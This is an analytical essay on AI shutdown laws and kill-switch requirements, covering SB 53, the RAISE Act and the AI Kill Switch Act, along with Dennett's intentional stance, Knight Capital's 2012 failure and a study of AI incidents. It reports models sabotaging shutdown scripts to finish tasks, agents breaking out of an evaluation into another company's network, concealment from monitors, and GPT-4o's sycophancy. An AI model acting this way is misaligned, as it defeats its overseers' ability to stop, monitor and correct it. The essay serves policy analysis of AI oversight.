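SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on the largest developers but dropped the shutdown requirement. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes the law's requirements as largely about public reporting. Large developers must publish a safety framework every year, covering how they identify, assess and reduce major risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent (California Legislature committee analysis, 2025). A developer that was unable to stop its model could therefore still comply by reporting the incident on time.

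SB 53 can create a duty to halt indirectly. It requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it does not. A company that wrote "we will shut the model down if it evades our monitoring" would have to keep that promise, just as it would have had to follow its protocol under SB 1047. But it could leave the promise out, or remove it later if it published the change and its reasons.

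New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden them to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, which covered release but did not require shutdown. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found four recurring measures in American and foreign legislation on the most advanced models, including a safety protocol, its publication and a risk assessment. Lawmakers evidently agree more easily on documentation requirements than on when a developer should have to stop.

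On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The order told the state's Government Operations Agency to convene experts, who had two months to recommend changes to the law, but it did not require any company to build a switch. The experts were to consider, among other subjects, a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually verifying that it works. SB 1047 had provided only for a yearly audit of overall compliance. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, correctly described the order as reviving parts of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. However, he had vetoed it because of which models it covered, so the order was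 less of a reversal than it looks.

The experts' report came out on 18 November. It recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state have authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and that developers of large systems would have to show they can shut their models down. The article also reports a proposal to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

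How far a demonstration can be trusted depends on who observes it. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. To address this concern, the report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

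The recommendations have no legal force. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI praising their detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. Acting on the recommendations will more probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January and has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can propose new bills from 7 December.

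### What the companies have promised

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text contains no pledge to build a "kill switch", although CNBC reported one in a headline and the description stuck. A company could keep its commitments and still have no quick way to stop a model that passed every test and then went wrong in use. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes such thresholds more accurately, as one of the few mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a future release.

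Four more companies have joined since, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies add detail to the Seoul promise, and the three best-known differ in how much halting they provide for.

Anthropic's promises went furthest at first. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. A 2025 version added a self-imposed duty to halt models already in use. If one proved too dangerous for its safeguards and no interim fix was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw it and replace it with a weaker model. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The policy now relies more on published risk reports and safety goals, which let outsiders judge the company's decisions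 but not predict them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the policy does cover training runs in progress. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* mostly attaches its conditions to release and to large-scale use inside the company. Its third version, from September 2025, also covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Few corporate documents describe AI as an agent so explicitly. But recognising this risk does not by itself provide a shutdown method that would work despite the interference.

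Somebody has to decide to use a shutdown mechanism, even one that no model could interfere with. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its network in July without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. A shutdown switch at OpenAI would not have helped during those four days, because nobody there knew of a reason to use it.

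## What it means for a safeguard to be neutral about agency

Most of these laws and bills would have a company stop its system in the same way whatever had gone wrong with it. Whether that makes a shutdown requirement neutral between the tool picture and the agent picture depends on which of three senses of "neutral" is meant. A safeguard is neutral in reason if the justification for it does not depend on the system having goals, neutral in design if its specification does not, and neutral in effect if its success does not. These are working distinctions, not established terms in law or engineering, and they help because a safeguard can be neutral in one sense and not in another.

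| Safeguard | In reason | In design | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fuse | Neutral: overheated wires start fires | Neutral: a current rating | Neutral: excess current melts the wire, whatever caused it |
| Door lock | Not neutral: some people want to get in | Not neutral: it must withstand picking and drilling | Not neutral: it depends on the intruder's skill |
| Shutdown mechanism | Disputed | Depends on the wording | Not neutral if the system can interfere with it |

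A fuse is neutral only about the appliances on its circuit, which can't reach the fuse box. People can, and some who were tired of blown fuses have bridged them with coins and nails. The fuse then fails because somebody wanted the current to keep flowing. Likewise, a shutdown mechanism is as neutral in effect as a fuse for as long as the AI system can't reach it.

SB 1047's shutdown clause was neutral about agency in its design because it did not mention interference by the model. A legislator who feared only malfunctions and one who feared only resistance by the model could both have voted for it, though only the first would have had a neutral reason. A switch that complied with the clause might still have stopped a faulty model but not one that tampered with the switch.

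A specification can address a system's interference with shutdown without mentioning goals. A recital of the EU's AI Act, which Perez quotes, calls for operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself". An inspector could test for that without any opinion about what the system is trying to do. But a switch that meets this standard costs more than one that doesn't, and a company asked to pay for it may reasonably want to know why anyone expects its system to override anything. Justifying the extra expense may therefore depend on claims about the system's goals.

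### A program that undoes a halt

A program can interfere with a shutdown without having anything that most people would call a goal. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running other programs across many servers, lets an operator set how many copies of a service should run. A component called a controller repeatedly compares that number with the number actually running and starts new copies to make up any shortfall. In iximiuz Labs' training exercise *The reconcile loop*, students delete a running copy and see a replacement within a second.

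Suppose an engineer discovers that an AI agent is sending customers' files to an outside server. Each time the engineer stops the agent's process, a controller that maintains a required number of copies starts a new one almost at once. The controller makes the halt less likely to succeed, so it is resisting in the behavioural sense of the word, yet it has no representation of the engineer or of a shutdown. According to the Kubernetes documentation, one such controller does not distinguish between copies it deleted and copies that someone else deleted. The engineer can stop the agent by setting the required number of copies to zero, and the controller then removes any that remain.

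An agent's model might instead find a script that is about to switch off its computer, and edit the script so that the agent can finish its task. In experiments that Perez describes, several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism for this purpose. As with the controller, the first attempt to halt the agent fails and the files keep leaving. If the engineer write-protects the script and tries again, the model may get the same result another way, such as by renaming the script or stopping the timer that triggers it. Only observation will show whether it does. The controller can defeat a halt only by starting another copy, and an engineer can learn this by reading its settings.

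Observers can easily confuse strategic resistance with rule-following. Among more than a thousand incidents of AI harm, Perez found only two in which a system strategically resisted a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022. A rule to find a safer place to pull over would produce the same behaviour.

### Treating a system as if it had goals

Engineers already use the language of goals for simple machinery. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares a controller to a thermostat and describes it as something that "tries to move" the servers closer to a desired state. The philosopher Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, set out an influential account of when such language is worth using. It distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which Dennett calls stances:

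- From the physical stance, one works from the condition of the parts and the laws of nature. A computer full of floodwater will not start.
- From the design stance, one assumes that the system will work as designed. A typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin.
- From the intentional stance, one ascribes goals and information to the system and works out the most rational action for something with those goals and that information.

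Dennett's main example is a chess computer. The best chess programs of 1971 were already so complex that even their designers could not predict their moves by following the program, so an opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. Adopting this intentional stance is a practical decision, since a player who refuses to will lose more games. Dennett does not claim that the computer really has desires.

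The choice of stance depends on one's job. In Dennett's account, someone playing against a machine takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance, the only one from which anyone can predict a breakdown. A person responsible for stopping an AI system may have to do all three jobs. A burnt-out relay, a controller that restarts the system and a model that edits scripts can each defeat the same shutdown command, and the engineer would foresee each in a different way. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that applies Dennett's ideas to AI safety, sensibly concludes that people should stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and ask how much sense it makes to treat a given system as one.

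Dennett's account is very permissive, however. It applies even to a thermostat, whose behaviour can be predicted correctly by saying that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which talk of goals is legitimate only if it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single trigger and a single movement explain everything it does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. But when an animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different signs, only the food links those episodes. Ascribing a goal to this animal also allows a kind of prediction that is otherwise unavailable, such as "It will go after that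 rabbit somehow".

The restarting controller fails this test because one condition always produces one response. A single edited script isn't enough to pass it either, since a model might have a habit of tidying up any script it finds. But if the model edits the script in one trial, renames it in another and disables the timer in a third, and the only thing these actions have in common is that they keep the computer on until the task is done, the model meets Bennett's condition. Someone planning to stop the model should expect it to stay running by one means or another.

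So the difference matters in practice, though it isn't a difference in whether the system has a mind. With the controller, an engineer can list the ways it might undo a halt and block each one. With a system that meets Bennett's condition, nobody can complete that list, so the shutdown has to work without a complete list. Bennett adds that the condition is a matter of degree, which fits AI agents well, since a model might find two ways around an obstacle and then give up.

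Ascribing a goal to a system also doesn't replace examining it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to Dennett's reliance on ideal rationality and stresses that the intentional stance involves no commitment about a system's internal workings. He recalls Dennett's example of two robots that imitate the same woman using different programs. The same beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions, but one robot may not match her delays and mistakes. A person trying to shut a system down can't ignore such differences, because a slow or clumsy response may be the best opportunity to stop it.

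### The incidents that would trigger the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require technical capabilities whose design is neutral about agency, such as being able to stop inference, but its conditions for an emergency order are less neutral. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after a "covered incident", and the bill defines four kinds.

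The clause on interference with a shutdown covers sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system. "Sabotage" implies a purpose, but "interference" does not, and the clause does not specify who or what must interfere. It is therefore neutral about agency, and would cover a model that edits a script, a controller that restarts the model and an employee who unplugs the alarm. Engineers could usually establish the facts from their own records. However, the clause applies only after somebody has given the instruction, so it does not help with a dangerous system that nobody has yet tried to stop.

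The clause on **unintended conduct that does great harm** covers a system that has caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through conduct that a developer or operator did not intend. Only human intentions matter, so a trading agent that loses $100 million through a misplaced decimal point qualifies, as does one that loses it in pursuit of a goal. This clause is also neutral about agency, but it applies only after the damage is done.

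In the third kind of incident, the system conceals its own "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Some of these are harder to establish than others. Investigators can discover a hidden action by comparing the logs with what happened. They might infer a hidden capability if a model failed a test and later performed the same task easily, though a bad test would give the same result. A system can hide an intention only if it has one. The word "concealment" also suggests a purpose. A crashed logging program hides everything a system does, but few people would say that it conceals anything.

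**A "loss-of-control scenario".** The bill defines this as a scenario in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It gives four examples:

- behaving contrary to instructions in a high-stakes context, such as critical infrastructure
- altering safety restrictions without authorisation
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorised access to its own weights

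The words "including with respect to", which link the examples to the definition, are ambiguous. They could mean that each example automatically counts as pursuing an unintended goal, in which case officials need only show that the event happened. Or they could mean that the examples only illustrate where such a goal might appear, in which case officials must still show the goal. The second reading fits the grammar better, but it would produce odd results. Suppose the software running a water-treatment plant disregards an instruction because of a fault and causes $20 million of damage but no deaths. The Secretary could not act, because the damage is too small for the clause on great harm and a fault is not a goal, but could act if the software had done the same damage while pursuing an unintended goal.

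U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an earlier Senate bill sponsored by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, uses the term more broadly. It lists seven kinds of loss-of-control scenario, and only one of them mentions goals. Others include behaving contrary to instructions and operating beyond the intended scope, so the bakery agent that ordered too much flour would qualify. That breadth is tolerable in deciding what a federal testing programme should look for, but it is far too broad for a power to switch off a commercial service. The House drafters had good reason to narrow the term, but they could have set a threshold of harm or required a high-stakes context in every case, without making anyone look for a goal.

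A news report on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office defines a loss-of-control scenario more simply than the bill does, as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. That definition would be a neutral trigger, and arguably a better one, but it leaves out the word "goal", on which the bill's definition depends.

### Who would have to prove a goal

The developer would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so its staff would have to decide, before anyone else, whether they had seen a fault or the pursuit of an unintended goal. They would have an incentive to call it a fault, because the company need not report a fault that does little damage and doesn't interfere with a shutdown.

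The Secretary would then have to determine that an incident had occurred. The bill sets no standard of evidence for this and requires no hearing before an order. Fox News rightly lists the amount of evidence needed among the questions legislators still have to settle. The Secretary could subpoena documents and testimony to help establish what the system did. If the company challenged the order in the appeals court, the judges would have to decide what "goal" means, because the bill does not define it.

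Researchers could not offer those judges an agreed method for measuring goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure it objectively, whether by observing behaviour or by probing a model's internal states. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains part of the problem by comparing language models with animals. An observer can safely assume that a dog wants food, and so can infer from its behaviour what it believes about an unattended plate. With a language model, the observer knows neither its drives nor its beliefs, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

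*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more hopeful result by Amin and Singh. Experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can observe everything and redesign the agent's surroundings at will. The agent must also pursue its goal optimally and keep doing so in new surroundings. Language models are unlikely to meet the last two conditions.

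An official would not need such certainty. Investigators could run the model again in an isolated copy of its original environment, block the route it took and see whether it reached the same result another way. This would use Bennett's condition as a rule of evidence. The test would take time, and the bill requires a company to preserve the weights only after it receives an order. Such experiments are therefore more likely to help a court review an order than to help the Secretary decide whether to issue one.

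Even if the investigators identify the model's goal, it may be one that the developer intended. A model that edits a shutdown script to finish its task is pursuing the task it was given. According to Fox News, OpenAI described the models in the July break-in as narrowly focused on solving the evaluation, which is what the company had asked them to do. A developer could argue that only the means were unintended and that no loss of control had occurred. The Secretary could answer that staying switched on, or getting into another company's network, had become a goal in its own right. But if every step towards a result counts as a goal, any unwanted step is the pursuit of an unintended goal, and the word "goal" excludes almost nothing. The clause on interference with a shutdown avoids this argument, at least when someone has given the order to stop.

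Good records do not necessarily settle what the goal was. Perez notes that the initial account of the July break-in described a single system straying in pursuit of its evaluation objective. About five weeks later, outside investigators who had studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The two accounts imply different goals, but anyone deciding whether to stop the agents only needed to know that they were inside another company's network.

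### A system that breaks out of a test

The definitions of "covered incident" and "loss-of-control scenario" both exclude whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion is partly reasonable. Carmakers do not report crash tests as crashes, and a company might test less if it risked an emergency order each time it provoked bad behaviour on purpose.

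A system that breaks out of its test environment is harder to classify, and the drafters may not have considered one. The published text is dated 13 July 2026, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. When the sponsors announced the bill, they cited the break-in as an example of the risks it would address (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). But Fox News says the event would "probably not" have triggered the emergency power, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* concludes that it may not qualify. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* puts the episode entirely outside the bill's scope. That goes too far, because the duty to maintain a shutdown capability applies whether or not an incident has occurred.

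The text also supports the opposite answer. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's network is not one. On this reading, the exclusion stops applying once the system gets out of the test, so the bill covers escapes. The developer could best reply that the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define and which might not require a controlled environment. The reading that covers escapes fits the purpose of the exclusion better, since Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of anyone's test. Still, an official with a few hours to act should not have to rely on a disputed interpretation.

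The gap is more serious if some AI systems pursue goals. Developers run their most capable models first in tests, sometimes with safeguards switched off, so an escape may be most likely during a test. If AI systems only malfunction, a test is a good place for faults to appear, and most of the harm is likely to come after release, when many more people are using the system.

State law already contains a narrower exclusion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The provision, as Perez quotes it, exempts only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exemption would not apply if a model did this to escape the test.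 Similar wording in the federal bill could exempt misbehaviour that testers set out to provoke while still covering a system that broke out of the test.

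## The argument from malfunction

The simplest case for a shutdown requirement treats an AI model like any other complicated machine. It would hold even if no AI system ever pursued a goal, so it offers the neutral reason that a legislator worried only about faults would need. The argument has four premises:

1. Complex systems fail in ways that nobody found before release.
2. The harm grows while a failing system keeps running.
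3. Stopping the system usually costs less than letting it continue.
4. Developers will not maintain an adequate means of stopping it unless somebody makes them.

The first three premises show only that a sensible developer would want to be able to shut its models down. The argument needs the fourth to show that the law should require this. A share-trading program that failed in 2012 is relevant to all four premises, and nobody thinks it had goals.

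### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the failure back nine years.

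In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter made Power Peg stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would then have sent orders indefinitely if activated. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August. The new code reused the marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installing the new code missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

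On the morning of 1 August, events ran as follows:

- From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff automated emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff seldom read them.
- After the opening, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, where the old code went on buying and selling long after it had filled them.
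- Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen lagged because of the volume.
- Technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.
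- After about 45 minutes the orders stopped. Knight had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares.

Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute the router ran. The SEC found that the firm had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Presumably someone could have disconnected it in the first minute. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

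### Faults that testing misses

Most accidents look preventable once somebody knows the cause, which weakens the objection that developers should find faults before release instead of preparing to stop them afterwards. The Knight case seems to support that objection, since the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the disaster. But Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data from a disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm responded with changes that would prevent the same mistake, and none of them affected SMARS.

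OpenAI had a similar experience in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

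The cause appears to have been combining changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release. This should catch the same fault but not necessarily others, and OpenAI concedes that its evaluations "won't catch everything".

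AI developers are in one respect worse off than Knight, whose engineers could have read the old code and noticed that the counter was gone. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so more of its faults are likely to be discovered only in use. Testing is still just as valuable, but this makes it a poor substitute for being able to shut the model down.

### Harm that grows while the system runs

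A halt helps only if there is still harm to prevent, and in many accidents there isn't. Perez cites a 2016 crash that killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car's cameras had not distinguished a white lorry trailer from the bright sky, and the car drove under it. Stopping the software a second later would not have saved the driver.

However, the same software was running in other cars. A fault in one copy of a program is usually present in every copy, so the same accident may happen again elsewhere. Aviation regulators applied this reasoning to the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash in March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, all before anyone had formally established the cause. According to Perez, the American order let aircraft already in the air continue only to their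 next planned landing.

The premise is weakest where the damage no longer depends on the system. If someone has used a model to make a fake video and posted it, shutting down the model leaves the video online. A manual shutdown is also of little use when the harm comes faster than anyone can react, as when an agent sells a portfolio before its owner has read the first confirmation. Such cases call for an automatic halt. Knight already had one elsewhere, for some of one trading group's strategies, which shut down when they exceeded set limits on profit and loss.

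### What stopping costs

When an alarm sounds, the operator can halt the system and then look for the cause, or look for the cause while it runs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *h* the harm per minute if it is, *t* the number of minutes the search will take and *c* the cost of the interruption. Halting first is cheaper on average if

*p* × *h* × *t* > *c*.

At Knight, *h* averaged about $10 million a minute. If the search would take ten minutes and there was only a one in ten chance that the alarm was real, interrupting the router would have been worth up to $10 million. The SEC gives no figure for the cost of an interruption, but SMARS usually handled around 1 per cent of US share trading, a small part of Knight's business. Nobody knew *h* at 9:31, which is a reason to decide beforehand when to stop.

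Designers of industrial machinery have generally accepted that interruptions are worth the disruption they cause, and their standards aim to limit that disruption. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, also known as ISO 13850, covers almost all machines, exempting hand-held and hand-operated ones and those for which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop function must work at all times and override all the machine's other functions, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people. After a stop, no start command may take effect until someone deliberately resets the device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. A Kubernetes controller that replaces every process an engineer stops would violate that rule.

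The ISO standard applies whether the emergency comes from a broken part, a person's behaviour or the machine's normal operation. It also requires that the person at the stop button not have to consider the effects of pressing it. The designer has to consider them in advance and make sure that the stop creates no new hazards. SB 1047's instruction about critical infrastructure left more of the effects to be considered during the emergency.

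A related standard, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine. Manufacturers use them to describe their products, as Universal Robots does on its user page *Stop Categories*. wenglor's *Stop Category* also lists which are allowed in an emergency. The last column below is only an analogy.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Permissible in an emergency? | Rough equivalent for an AI agent |
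|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Yes | Cutting power to the chips |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | Yes | Cancelling queued actions, then ending the process |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop but keeps its power | No | Pausing the agent but leaving its accounts open |

In the bakery example, the harness would still have sent the queued message at noon after a category 0 stop at the developer's data centre, whereas a category 1 stop would have cancelled the message before shutting the model down.

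An immediate loss of power could itself cause an accident in some systems. Perez explains that a chemical plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, so an abrupt halt can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. When sensors detect that a measurement has crossed a threshold, a control system responds and valves bring the plant to a safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide protection if that fails. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the process towards the safe state. US law assigns emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California also required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

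Even a stopped system can be dangerous. In July 2013 a crew parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

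These cases are a serious objection to the claim that stopping is always less harmful than continuing, but the premise is only that it usually is. They are a reason to design the shutdown together with the system, including whatever has to keep running afterwards, but not a reason to have no shutdown at all, since a chemical plant that nobody could shut down would be even more dangerous.

### Whether developers would do it anyway

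A law that only required AI developers to be able to switch off their servers would add little, since any company that hosts a model can already do that. Knight could presumably have disconnected its router, but it lacked a rule for when to do so, a person assigned to decide, and a quick way to tell which system was at fault. A switch is also less useful if it stops too much, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, because staff with no narrower option have good reason to hesitate over a doubtful alarm. An adequate shutdown capability therefore includes the means to stop part of a service, instructions for using it, and practice.

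A better objection is that developers have their own reasons to build all this. OpenAI needed no law to withdraw the GPT-4o update. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million, so this was a quick withdrawal on a very large scale. It was also an easy one, because users were complaining, the old version was available, and OpenAI did not have to interrupt the service or give up revenue from it. The episode shows that a developer can voluntarily maintain a good means of withdrawal, but not that it would use one when withdrawal was expensive.

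Knight had a strong incentive to prepare for a malfunction, because it would bear the losses itself, yet it had no procedure for halting the router. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. AI developers may have less reason to prepare, because much of the harm from a faulty model falls on other people.

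Yet the Knight case is awkward evidence for a new legal requirement, because the firm was already subject to one. Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders above a preset financial limit. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the department had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certification, believing that the firm complied. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a shutdown requirement on paper. The case therefore supports outside testing of the shutdown capability more clearly than it supports merely requiring developers to have that capability.

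There is a little direct evidence about AI companies. Perez found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no commitment to halt a model that is already running. Perez also cites a review of thirty deployed AI agents in which developers disclosed almost nothing about features for stopping them. This doesn't show that developers neglect the matter, since a company may have a capability it hasn't described, but it does mean that outsiders mostly cannot check. The premise is plausible, but it is the least secure of the four.

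### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

If developers generally lacked the means to stop their systems, that lack should explain most cases in which a harmful system kept running. The incident study by Perez tested something close to this. It drew its cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents from 2003 onwards. Perez used 80 of them to develop the coding rules that two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, applied to the rest. A further 187 were excluded because AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

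For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether stopping it would have been feasible. When their answers differed, Perez followed a procedure set in advance, which included deciding difficult cases personally. An apology, a lawsuit or a withdrawal after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 |
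| Nobody stopped it, though a stop was available | 340 |
| A stop was possible but absent, for lack of legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| A stop was possible but absent, for lack of technology | 126 |

A stop was possible in principle in all 1,213 incidents, but none occurred in 972 of them. Real-time technical cutoffs accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. The rest resulted from decisions by companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers. Microsoft, for instance, took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages.

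COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, illustrates a lack of authority to shut a system down. Researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and ending its use would have been technically easy. But no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it, and the courts that heard challenges did not halt its use.

It is hard to distinguish incidents where a stop was available from those where nobody had the authority to require one. For example, an operator might have been able to switch off its own system but had no duty to do so. The two models classified 273 of the 972 incidents differently on this point. The distinction matters little for the argument from malfunction, because under either classification the technical means to stop the system existed and nobody used them. This was true of 846 incidents (87 per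 cent), while the technology was missing in the other 13 per cent.

Another coding rule affects these figures more. Perez told the models to classify harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on online platforms as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Without those cases, legal gaps still outnumber technical ones by about two to one. But a reader who thinks the missing element was a reliable filter would count them as technical, which would put technical gaps ahead by 375 to 257. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this classification.

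The database contains only reported incidents, and a system that its operator quietly stopped before it did harm is unlikely to appear. The 80 per cent of incidents without a stop is therefore not an estimate for AI systems in general. The two models can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five.

The balance reverses for agentic systems, which in this study include self-driving cars and robots. Where a stop was possible but absent, authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, and only 6 involved software agents. In the Tesla crash, the missing technology was a way to detect the danger in time, which an off switch at the company's headquarters would not have provided. The figures suggest that requiring better technical means of stopping would help more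 with autonomous machines than with other AI, but they provide little evidence about the agents that companies now build from language models.

For ordinary tools, the lack of a duty to halt may be a bigger gap than the lack of an ability to halt. If a law requires only the ability, the supplier of a biased scoring program can comply at once and leave the program running. To cover such cases, a law would have to impose a duty to halt or give someone the power to order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act does provide for such orders, but a faulty scoring program would probably cause too little harm to meet its thresholds.

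## The argument from resistance

Knight's faulty router kept trading, but it did nothing to prevent anyone from disconnecting it. The second argument for a shutdown requirement concerns systems that might do so. It has four steps:

1. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running.
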